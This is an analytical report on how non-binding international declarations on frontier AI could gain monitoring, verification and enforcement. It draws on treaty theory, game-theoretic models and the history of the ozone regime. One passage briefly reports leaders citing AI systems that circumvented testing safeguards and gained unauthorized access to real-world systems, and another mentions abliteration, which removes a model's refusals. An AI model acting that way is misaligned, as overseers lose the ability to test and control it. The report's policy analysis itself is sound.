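# Adding Enforcement to International AI Declarations

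## What a declaratory agreement is and what enforcement adds

A declaratory agreement is an international text that sets out principles or aims but provides no means of checking or enforcing them. A recent example is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which 22 political leaders asked on 21 September for independent testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), common standards, and work on an international institution that could enable verification. The Call has no binding force, sets up no agency and does not specify the thresholds that would trigger action, as the Hindustan Times observed in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). To make it enforceable, governments would have to add a binding legal duty and a practical way to check compliance, judge violations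 and respond to them, although they can add either one without the other.

### Binding and enforced

Critics of declaratory agreements often say that they have no teeth. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said this of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The phrase conflates two defects. A text may create no legal duty, or it may create one but put nobody in charge of checking compliance.

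The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water has only the second defect. It is law and it is quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body, as Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization*. By contrast, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe has a standing overseer, the High Commissioner on National Minorities, whom Abbott and colleagues class among arrangements with weak legal obligation and imprecise rules. The Commissioner's formal mandate covers only conflict prevention, but in practice the office has pressed governments to respect both legal and non-legal norms.

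Legal force adds something by itself. When a state breaches a binding agreement, the injured state can make a legal claim, demand reparation and retaliate proportionately, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions of equal value. After a breach of a non-binding text, it can only protest and use political pressure. Governments bound by an agreement also have to argue from the text and its exceptions, and cannot simply plead that their interests have shifted. It is less clear how much legal force matters when no court or agency backs the treaty. Abbott and colleagues left that question to further research and offered only indirect evidence, which is that governments take great care over whether a text is binding and so presumably think it matters.

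### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues place agreements on three scales. *Obligation* is the degree to which a commitment legally binds its parties. *Precision* is the degree to which the rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorize or forbid. *Delegation* is the degree to which the parties have authorized third parties to implement, interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each scale is continuous and can vary independently of the others. Hard law is high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the wide middle range. The first four placements below come from Abbott and colleagues, and the last follows from their criteria.

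| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPs, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Test ban treaty (1963) | High | Quite high | Almost none |
| Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act, on security and cooperation in Europe (1975) | None, explicitly | Moderate | Little |
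| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (2026) | None | Low | None |

The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, which is a binding treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later agreements. It shows that a declaratory agreement can be a treaty rather than a declaration, since it legally bound its parties, but mostly to general exhortations.

Drafters can weaken obligations in a legally binding text in several ways. Under the UN climate convention, parties take action on greenhouse gases only after considering their own development priorities and circumstances. Members of the International Monetary Fund have to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Similar qualifiers appear even in non-binding texts. In the Paris text on Government.nl,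 developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, a few words later, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

Precision matters more in agreements between states than in domestic law. The United States can forbid "conspiracies in restraint of trade" and leave its courts to work out what that means. International courts and agencies are fewer and states use them less, so governments usually interpret for themselves the vague rules meant to bind them. Some provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully say whether a party has complied. The Call's request for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" would have this problem even if a treaty repeated it word for word, because an inspector would not know which models to check, which tests to require, or what result counts as failure. Still, a vague rule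 can restrain people more than a precise one. As Abbott and colleagues note, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

Delegation can be ranked on two scales, one for settling disputes and one for making and applying rules. The first runs from bargaining through mediation, non-binding arbitration and binding arbitration to courts that private parties can approach directly. The second starts with a forum for talks and moves through recommendations, confidential monitoring and monitoring with publicity, and eventually to binding regulations with central enforcement. Abbott and colleagues observe that judicial or quasi-judicial authority is almost never combined with commitments that are barely binding. Non-binding regimes instead get administrative offices that gather information or run programmes. This is a pattern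 in the regimes of 2000 and need not always hold, but it suggests that an AI monitoring office could plausibly grow out of a declaration, while a tribunal would probably have to wait for a treaty.

None of the three scales measures whether states obey the rules or how much the rules require of them. Abbott and colleagues left both out deliberately, so that it would be possible to test whether harder law produces more compliance. How much an agreement requires is called its depth, meaning how far it makes parties depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty can score high on all three scales while requiring only what its parties already do.

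### The four functions of enforcement

Enforcement here means four jobs, not a world police force. Virtually no international institution could meet that standard, and plenty of domestic law also works without close policing. To illustrate the four jobs, suppose governments had made the Call's first request binding, so that independent evaluators had to test every frontier model before its release.

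*Monitoring* means collecting information on what parties do, often from their own reports. For example, each government might file a yearly list of the models that companies on its territory had released, with the test results. This costs little, and publishing the reports puts some pressure on states that want to look trustworthy. But a government with something to hide can leave a model off the list.

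*Verification* means checking those reports without having to trust whoever wrote them. Inspectors might visit a data centre or compare a company's account of its computing with records from the chips.

*Judgment of compliance* comes next. A compliance body, which may be a committee, agency or court, decides whether a party has kept its obligations. Suppose a company lets its own engineers use an untested model for three months. The body would have to decide whether this counts as releasing the model. More inspection would not settle the question, because the facts are known and it is unclear what the rule means by "release".

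*Response* is whatever follows a finding of breach. International organisations can deny technical assistance or rights of participation. Financial institutions such as the World Bank have the most leverage because they can withhold money. Trade measures are stronger. The World Trade Organization cannot send troops or impose fines, but it both legitimates and limits retaliation by the injured state. UN Security Council sanctions are the most severe response. Abbott and colleagues give the example of Iraq, which the Council required to accept inspections, destroy weapons and pay compensation.

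Monitoring needs none of the other three functions, and an agreement may well include nothing else. Verification can also stand alone, since a government with satellites or seismometers can check on its rivals without any treaty body and keep the results to itself. It does need a precise claim or rule to check against. Judgment can do without verification when the breach is public. A trade panel can read a tariff schedule or a subsidy law, but judging a secret training run would require verification because there is no comparable document to read.

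Of the four, response depends most on the others. A single state may cut off aid or leave a treaty without asking anyone whether a breach took place. But an organisation that withholds a benefit because of a breach must first decide that there was one, so it needs some power to interpret the rule, even if its charter doesn't mention a court. Response without verification is also the combination most likely to go wrong, because parties may punish a state that complied or fail to punish one that cheated. Either mistake gives the other parties less reason to comply.

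### How machinery arrives later

Hardening a commitment means moving it from soft law towards hard law. Most ways of doing this involve treaties, which take effect in steps. After negotiations, the parties adopt a text. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the step that fixes the text's form and content.

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, when a treaty requires ratification, *signature* shows that a state is willing to continue the process but does not yet bind it; the state must still, in good faith, avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. *Ratification* is the formal act by which a state then consents to be bound. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) notes that acceptance, approval and accession have the same legal effect. *Entry into force* is when the treaty becomes law for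 the states that have consented, often at a set time after a fixed number of states have ratified or acceded, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022).

The Call and the Paris Declaration were signed only in the everyday sense, since neither text is subject to ratification or enters into force. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to make that clear.

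From there, governments have five main legal routes to stronger machinery:

- A new treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was openly aspirational. The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned part of it into binding duties, with modest institutions to implement them. A new treaty binds only the states that join it.
- A protocol, which is a further treaty attached to an earlier one. SPREP (2025), the Pacific region's environment programme, describes an optional protocol as a source of additional rights and obligations that states ratify independently. A state can therefore belong to the parent treaty and stay out of the part with the machinery.
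- An amendment, which changes the treaty's own text. Many treaties lay down a procedure for this. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that has not accepted the amendment carries on under the old text, so that for some years the parties may owe one another different things.
- A decision of the parties. Many treaties have a regular conference at which the parties can adopt procedures, and sometimes binding rules, under powers that the treaty already gives them. This usually saves a round of ratifications. It works only if the founders granted the power at the start.
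- National law. A parliament turns the international commitment into a duty on companies, with a regulator and courts behind it. No other country has to agree, and the law's reach is limited to those over whom that country has jurisdiction.

Protocols, amendments and treaty-based decisions all require an existing treaty, so a text like the Call can harden directly only by the first route or the last, unless its supporters begin with a framework convention and build on that. A norm can also harden slowly without anyone signing anything. If states follow it for long enough and come to treat it as law, it becomes customary international law, and the Samoa Ombudsman gives the Universal Declaration as an example. Agreements do not harden automatically. Abbott and colleagues mention the whaling regime, which changed in substance but stayed about as legally hard as before, and the move from fixed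 to floating exchange rates, where the rules grew softer.

### What training and deployment involve

Agreements on frontier AI can place duties at different points in the life of a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer runs data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. In the first stage, pre-training, which can take months, the model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text. In post-training, the developer uses human ratings, worked examples or tasks that a computer can grade to adjust the model further, so that it follows instructions and handles longer jobs.

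A model's training compute is the amount of calculation used to train it, counted in operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a rule applies to a training run. Thresholds appeal to rule-makers because a developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a rough proxy for capability, because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

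Deployment means putting the trained model to use. A developer can use the model internally. It can offer access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, which lets it watch for misuse, add restrictions or switch the service off. Or it can publish the weights, in which case anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also alter the weights so that the model stops refusing requests, a practice known as abliteration. The Paris signatories acknowledge its risks in the text on Government.nl. The same developers promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". The phrase "within their control" excludes every downloaded copy.

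The rest of that phrase addresses a gap in any rule that starts at public release, since a model in training or testing may already be running code and using tools. The leaders behind the Call cited AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, which a model can do before release. They asked for "pre-deployment" testing, but what that covers would depend on whether a treaty or statute counted internal use as deployment.

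## Theory: whether starting without enforcement helps or hinders

Governments often sign a declaration because they cannot yet agree on anything stronger. Scholars disagree about whether that first text helps lead to stronger rules. The management school holds that states mostly keep their promises and that most breaches come from confusion or incapacity, so talks and practical help can do much to improve compliance. The enforcement school replies that states keep their promises because they promise little, and that they won't make real sacrifices for long unless they face a credible penalty for cheating.

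### The case for starting soft

A binding and precise treaty with its own oversight body takes a lot of work to negotiate. Lawyers have to examine each clause, ministries have to clear the text and legislatures have to ratify it. A government that joins also gives up some freedom to change its mind. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that governments, firms and activists often prefer an agreement that is less binding, less precise or delegates less authority, because it is easier to reach and works better under uncertainty. They accept that hard law also has advantages.

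Because AI is a new technology, a government may doubt that training compute will still be a useful proxy for capability in five years, and so might refuse a binding compute threshold. It might still agree to exchange data on training runs, which would later help show whether a threshold makes sense.

*Pathways to international cooperation* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) examines how states move from one level or type of cooperation to another. States can harden a text that many governments have already adopted, or they can begin with strict rules in a small group and admit others over time.

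Talks can also change what governments want. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes treaty-making as a process in which states "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". Before the United States took its final position on the Vienna Convention for the ozone layer, the State Department had to clear the draft with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other offices, each with its own view of the problem. Officials who expect to administer the agreement also have a reason to look past the current crisis. Governments then work through their different views with one another, sometimes for years. The first conference on the ozone layer met in 1977, eight years before states adopted the convention.

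Governments that doubt others would obey strict rules may still agree on looser ones, and Chayes and Chayes think such an agreement can be the start of more serious work on the problem. By their reasoning, though, the benefit comes from preparing the agreement rather than signing it, and a declaration that a few diplomats draft in a month involves hardly any ministries in that preparation.

Existing institutions can also extend cooperation by interpreting rules that states have already accepted. The governing board of the International Monetary Fund used its power to interpret the fund's founding agreement to settle whether the fund could attach economic conditions to its loans. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, see a similar opening in the non-binding interpretations that tribunals and other bodies give to binding rules. States that want more cooperation can get it this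 way without a new round of consent, but they give up some control over the rules. A bare declaration creates no body that could interpret it, which is a reason to found a forum or secretariat rather than issue a text alone.

### Management instead of punishment

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with their treaties, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify this. They ask how a statistician should count Iraq, which respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite belief, that states comply only when it is in their interest, is equally impossible to prove. They choose their assumption because it is more useful to people who design treaties, and they give several reasons to find it plausible.

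States comply with treaties partly because officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they follow the existing rule by default. States also negotiate the content of a treaty and need not join it, so the rules usually reflect their interests to some degree. Finally, a legal duty is itself a reason to comply. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with a defence of its own or some other limited move. Building the same defence in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries.

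Chayes and Chayes attribute many apparent breaches to causes other than a decision to cheat. One cause is that treaty language is often ambiguous. For example, world trade rules prohibited import quotas, so Nixon administration lawyers invented an arrangement in which Japanese steel producers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States. The American government imposed no official quota, so it is arguable whether it broke the rule.

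States may also lack the capacity to comply. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent has to change how power companies and drivers behave, which requires laws, technical staff and money. Limits on AI training would raise the same difficulty, since most developers are companies. And some treaties aim at social and economic changes that take years, so a state can be behind schedule without having defied the treaty.

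If this diagnosis is right, the remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes regard military and economic sanctions as costly, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect. They also think that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of overall compliance, and that this level depends on what the treaty protects. A fishing agreement can survive some overfishing. A ban on training a model that could cause a catastrophe would need much higher compliance, because a single breach might be enough to cause one.

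As evidence that deliberate violation is rare, Chayes and Chayes cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. In two hundred years of American foreign relations, he found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. But the number may be small because governments avoid commitments that would become inconvenient.

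### What a high compliance rate can hide

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, make that objection in general form. They accept that states usually comply and that formal enforcement is rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The players make few mistakes in either district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras in her district switched to easier pieces.

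Governments choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break. A compliance rate therefore means little unless one also knows the depth of the agreement. Downs and colleagues estimate depth by comparing what a treaty requires with the situation at signing or with the previous trend. They admit that this measure is crude, but it reveals some strikingly shallow agreements. For example, the second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

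Both schools cite oil pollution from tankers as support. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect.

The management school credits transparency, since an inspector can check a ship's equipment in port. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. One day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine. Transparency and punishment changed together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. But it's hard to use the case to argue that transparency alone would have been enough.

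They also describe the Mediterranean Plan, a soft agreement against marine pollution that won general support by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping. By the mid-1990s, the plan had made no progress and pollution had increased.

Downs and colleagues concede, however, that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Declarations could therefore help if they spread ideas that change what governments want. But policymakers know much less about how to bring about such a change deliberately than about how to impose a penalty. The disagreement is thus limited to agreements that leave their parties with a strong reason to cheat.

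### Why deeper limits need faster detection

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of such agreements. Suppose two states agree to limit the training of frontier models. In each round, which might be a month or a year, each state chooses whether to comply. If both comply, each gets R. If both cheat, each gets P, which is less than R. A state that cheats while the other complies gets T, which is more than R. Each state weights the next round's payoff by d, a number between 0 and 1. A high d means the state cares about the future and expects the relationship to last.

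Assume that a state discovers its rival's cheating after k rounds and then cheats too, for good. A payoff of 1 in every round from now on is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which equals 1/(1 − d). Permanent compliance is therefore worth R/(1 − d). A cheater gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth

T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + P·dᵏ/(1 − d).

Compliance is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ. Moving the terms around gives

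dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Let T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If discovery takes one round, d has to be at least 0.5. If it takes four rounds, d⁴ has to be at least 0.5, so d has to be at least about 0.84.

Deeper limits tend to raise T, because a state that secretly trains at full speed gains more over a rival that has stopped than over one that has slowed down. The table keeps R at 3 and P at 1. Its last column shows the slowest detection that still sustains the agreement when d is 0.9.

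| T | (T − R)/(T − P) | Lowest d if k = 1 | Lowest d if k = 4 | Slowest detection at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 6 rounds |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 rounds |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 round |

A deeper limit should also make mutual compliance more valuable, which counteracts the greater temptation to defect. If R rises from 3 to 4 while T rises from 5 to 9, detection can take up to four rounds. The ratio returns to 0.5 only if R reaches 5. So the result depends on temptation growing faster than the benefits of compliance.

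In the tariff model that Downs and colleagues use, larger tariff cuts require longer punishments for breaches. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and weight the next period's payoffs at 0.95 of the current period's. A 5 percent cut holds if each breach brings two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment supports a cut of at most 37.19 percent. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the breach, whether or not that loss matches the harm to the victim. The injured country can punish the violator by raising its own tariffs, so no central authority is necessary.

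If nobody monitors the parties to a declaration, k is very large and dᵏ is close to zero, so the condition fails whenever T is greater than R. Such an agreement can survive among self-interested states only if none of them gains by breaking it, or if they can watch one another by their own means.

The model also assumes that punishment will still work when it comes. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes that retaliation can fail when current gains shift the future balance of power. A state that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting military lead would not fear a return to P, since its rival could no longer impose it. Inspectors would have to detect the run before it produced that lead, and whether they could is a technical question.

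### Many members or strict rules

With more than two states, the problem also includes which states join. The economist Scott Barrett studies treaties that must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a small example of this reasoning, each of twenty countries can spend 4.5 units on cutting pollution, and each one that does so provides 1 unit of benefit to every country, including itself.

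If four countries acted together, each would pay 4.5 and receive only 4. With five, each would receive 5, a net gain of 0.5. If one of the five left, the other four would stop their efforts and it would lose that gain, so it stays. A sixth country has no reason to join, because it already receives 5 without paying and would net only 1.5 as a member. The treaty therefore stops at five members, although each of the twenty countries would net 15.5 if they all took part.

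If the cost is 18.5 instead, a group gains only once it has nineteen members, so the treaty attracts almost everyone. But full cooperation would then be worth only 1.5 to each country, so broad membership goes with small gains. Barrett suspected something similar of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Downs and colleagues quote his 1994 judgment that the protocol "may not have increased global net benefits substantially" compared with what states would have done anyway.

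The example leaves out any penalty for staying outside. If members restricted trade with outsiders, or refused to sell them advanced chips, more countries might join even when the rules were strict.

Downs and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from domestic politics. Leaders know that an industry may demand protection during a recession and reward them for granting it. They therefore prefer penalties that prevent constant cheating but allow an occasional breach. A treaty that admits only states with little need to cheat can set stricter rules and punish violations more heavily, which may be why many deep regimes are small. The 1996 article left open whether governments have to choose between breadth and depth, which Downs later tested with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom.

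Starting with a small group of states might have fewer drawbacks for AI training than for climate policy, if the group included the states that host frontier developers or control the supply of advanced chips. A small agreement would do little good if one of those states stayed out.

### Why a lasting deal is harder to strike

The repeated game takes the terms of the agreement as given, but governments first have to choose among many possible agreements, and they disagree about which is best. Fearon models both this choice and the enforcement that follows. In the enforcement stage, states play a prisoner's dilemma in continuous time and face the same condition as above. He adds that an even deal between equally powerful states is easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat.

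In the first stage, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. They hold out until one gives in, and both lose from the delay. Patience makes enforcement easier, but at this stage it makes both states hold out for longer. To a state that cares about the future, another year of waiting seems a small loss compared with decades of better terms.

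Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one and both states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the equilibrium with the most delay, they agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. If the discount rate falls to 2 percent, the same formula gives about 18 percent, and the average wait rises from one year to five. The effect remains when neither state knows how much delay hurts the other, because each may hold out to show that it can wait.

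World trade talks fit the pattern. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. Fearon reads the early Cold War the same way. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon offers such cases only as a preliminary assessment.

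The result also depends on states having a limited choice of deals. When they can choose any compromise between their positions, some models predict immediate agreement and others still predict long delays. A credible deadline can speed up agreement, and so can states' fear that others will make a deal without them.

Institutions can also help by creating precedents, letting governments trade concessions across issues and making failure more embarrassing. This somewhat supports starting without enforcement, because a declaration that leads to regular meetings could make it easier to bargain over enforcement later. But the more durable the regime looks, the more its members have to gain from fighting over its rules.

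If governments believe that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have little reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects them to discuss how monitoring might become possible, sign vague texts for political purposes or not negotiate at all. In the 1950s, American officials argued that they could not enforce arms limits without inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet government refused inspections, and the talks had little substance. Serious work began in 1963 on a limited test ban, which covered tests that each side could detect for itself.

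Quick agreement on a declaration is therefore weak evidence of agreement on terms, because the signatories may have left out every question that divides them. For frontier AI, those questions would include where to set a compute threshold, whose companies it would stop and who could inspect their data centres. A declaration may only postpone bargaining over them until verification becomes practical. Progress could then slow just when enforcement first looks possible, because the terms would start to matter.

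### When a soft text gets in the way

Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft law often work against each other, though most scholars treat them as alternatives or complements. States that dislike a treaty can sponsor a non-binding text with different rules and cite it in disputes over what the treaty means. Others may negotiate a new treaty to override an existing guideline, or issue one declaration to counter another. These contests can lead governments to fight over the wording of a declaration as if it were binding, and can make the meaning of the treaty less certain.

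A soft text can also take the place of a hard one by relieving the pressure for it, since governments can point to a signing ceremony as proof that they have acted. According to Fearon, Dulles backed the Open Skies proposal of 1955 partly to divert public and allied pressure for arms control when he thought the United States was doing well in the arms race. On AI, an opponent of the mandatory testing in the Call for Control could cite the Paris Declaration, with its testing "where appropriate", as evidence that companies are already dealing with the problem.

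This possibility is hard to prove in any given case. If no treaty follows a declaration, the declaration may have displaced one, or a treaty may never have had enough support.

### Where the two schools predict different things

Both schools expect high compliance, so a high compliance rate doesn't help to decide between them. They differ in their other predictions. The first three rows below come from the tests that Downs and colleagues propose, and the last two follow from the arguments on each side.

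| What to look at | Management school | Enforcement school |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements without penalties | Some require large changes, and the parties still comply | Nearly all require little that the parties would not have done anyway |
| Rules that become stricter over time | Clearer rules, assistance and reporting are enough | Penalties grow with the rules, or breaches increase |
| Causes of breaches | Ambiguity, lack of capacity and delay | Often a deliberate choice by a state that could have complied |
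| Exposure of a breach without any penalty | The state usually returns to compliance after talks and help | The breach continues if it is profitable enough |
| What comes before new machinery | Years of talks in which governments revise their aims | Cheaper detection, lower costs of compliance or a usable penalty, with or without a declaration |

A list of breaches is in some ways better evidence than a list of treaties. Governments avoid agreements they expect to break, so agreements with a strong temptation to cheat are underrepresented among treaties. Those that do exist should account for a disproportionate share of the violations.

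Fearon also suggests getting around the problem by following a whole issue, such as nuclear arms, over several decades. A researcher can then look at the years when nobody negotiated seriously and ask whether leaders believed they were giving up a valuable agreement because they could not enforce it. If poor enforcement blocked deep cooperation, we would expect those leaders to have looked hard for better ways to monitor one another.

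The negotiating record is the place to test the claim that non-binding texts displace binding ones. The claim would gain support if the states that resisted a binding treaty had earlier backed the declaration and then cited it as a reason to go no further.

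## Case histories: ozone, chemicals, human rights and trade

Governments have added enforcement mechanisms to weaker agreements on ozone, hazardous chemicals, torture and trade. Researchers study such histories by process tracing, which means reconstructing the sequence of decisions from drafts, minutes and memoirs to see who wanted what, and when. The method can rule out some explanations, because a cause cannot come after its effect, and it can show how one step led to the next. But researchers cannot test whether the stronger agreement would have come without the weaker one. And because we chose these four cases for having gained enforcement mechanisms, we cannot use them to estimate how often weak agreements do so.

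### Ozone: limits first, then machinery

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In the talks that led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, the United States and several other countries wanted international limits. The European Community would accept only a cap on production capacity, so the convention required countries to cooperate on research and exchange data but did not limit any chemical. In a separate resolution, countries asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the talks, with 1987 as the target for a protocol.

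Governments met that target. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) originally required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer. Every party had to report its production, imports and exports each year.

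The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force in 1989. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and industrial countries that exported them to non-parties had to count the exports as their own consumption. Bans on products that contained the chemicals were to follow, and possibly a wider ban on goods made with them. Werksman (1996) reports in *Compliance and Transition* that the parties listed the products but decided in 1993 that the wider ban was not yet feasible.

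A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol stood to lose suppliers and customers, and the loss grew with each new member, whereas the outsider in Barrett's pollution example benefited from its neighbours' efforts without contributing. A non-party could avoid the trade restrictions by proving with data that it met the same limits as members. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that 22 states had submitted data for this purpose by the end of 1995, and that the protocol's compliance committee had accepted the data from 13 of them.

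### Tightening the limits without fresh ratification

Scientists and negotiators expected the first limits to need revision, so the protocol has two procedures for changing them. An *amendment* can add new chemicals or institutions, but binds only the states that ratify it. An *adjustment* can change the size and timing of cuts for chemicals already on the list, and it binds every party, including those that voted against it.

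An adjustment starts with a scientific and economic assessment, which the parties must carry out at least every four years. The secretariat circulates any proposal six months before the meeting, where the parties try to reach consensus. Under the 1987 text, if they failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The new limits normally take effect six months after the official notice. For example, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* (1996) went out on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect for all parties on 5 August. A government that objects can leave the protocol after a notice period, but then it faces the trade limits.

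The power was narrow, since the parties could use an adjustment to speed up or deepen a cut but not to regulate a new chemical.

| Date | Legal form | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, Vienna | Framework convention | Research, data exchange, regular meetings |
| 1987, Montreal | Protocol | A 50 percent cut in main CFCs, yearly reports, trade limits |
| 1990, London | Adjustment, amendment and decisions | End of main CFCs by 2000, more chemicals, a fund, an interim compliance procedure |
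| 1992, Copenhagen | Adjustment, amendment and decisions | End of CFCs by 1996 in industrial countries, more chemicals, a permanent fund and compliance procedure |
| 2016, Kigali | Amendment | Cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but spare the ozone layer |

### A fund and a weak committee

The fund pays developing countries the extra cost of meeting the limits. It began in 1990 with $240 million on an interim basis.

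Late in the 1987 talks, the American delegation proposed an elaborate compliance procedure, which some Europeans took for an attempt to clutter the agenda. Negotiators settled for a single sentence requiring the parties to consider procedures at their first meeting. A group of lawyers began work in 1989, and in 1990 the parties adopted an interim procedure with an Implementation Committee of five governments, while Norway and others kept pressing for a tougher one. The permanent procedure, adopted in 1992, has a committee of ten and a list of possible responses: assistance, cautions, and suspension of rights under the protocol, including rights to trade. The committee can only discuss cases, publish its reports and make recommendations to the meeting of all parties, which decides what to do.

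Victor explains why the procedure did not become stronger. From 1990 the United States lost enthusiasm, because it regarded its payments to the fund as voluntary and did not want a committee to find otherwise. A few Latin American governments distrusted a strict process. The trade limits had pushed many developing countries to join even though they were unsure they could comply, so they too preferred a weak committee. Victor suggests negotiating the procedure together with the limits it will enforce, because a procedure left for later tends to be weak, especially when those limits are strict.

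The committee's first years provide limited evidence of what exposure can achieve without a penalty. In 1993 it invited nine governments to explain why they had persistently failed to report their baseline data, the figures against which cuts are measured. Six came, and five governments brought the data or sent it shortly before the meeting. But supplying a set of figures is easy, and annual reporting remained poor. In 1995 about half of the parties had still not sent their data for 1993.

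A threat worked faster. Mauritania sent its missing figures within days after the committee recommended withdrawing the status that gave it access to the fund. Victor thinks discussion and publicity worked better because tougher measures were available if they failed.

### Russia misses the deadline

Russia had inherited most of the Soviet chemical industry and supplied much of the region. In January 1992 it ratified the London amendment, which committed it to end its use of CFCs. It did not ratify the Copenhagen amendment, but the Copenhagen adjustment still brought its deadline forward to 1 January 1996.

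Russia stayed within its limits until then only because its economy had collapsed and its factories were producing less. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in asking the parties for relief, and it wanted up to five more years. The Implementation Committee treated the request as an admission that Russia expected not to comply, although Russia had not labelled it that way. Russia argued that the Soviet Union had ratified the original protocol, not Russia, and that the Soviet collapse was beyond its control and excused delay. Werksman thinks Russia raised these arguments to win sympathy, not to get out of the treaty.

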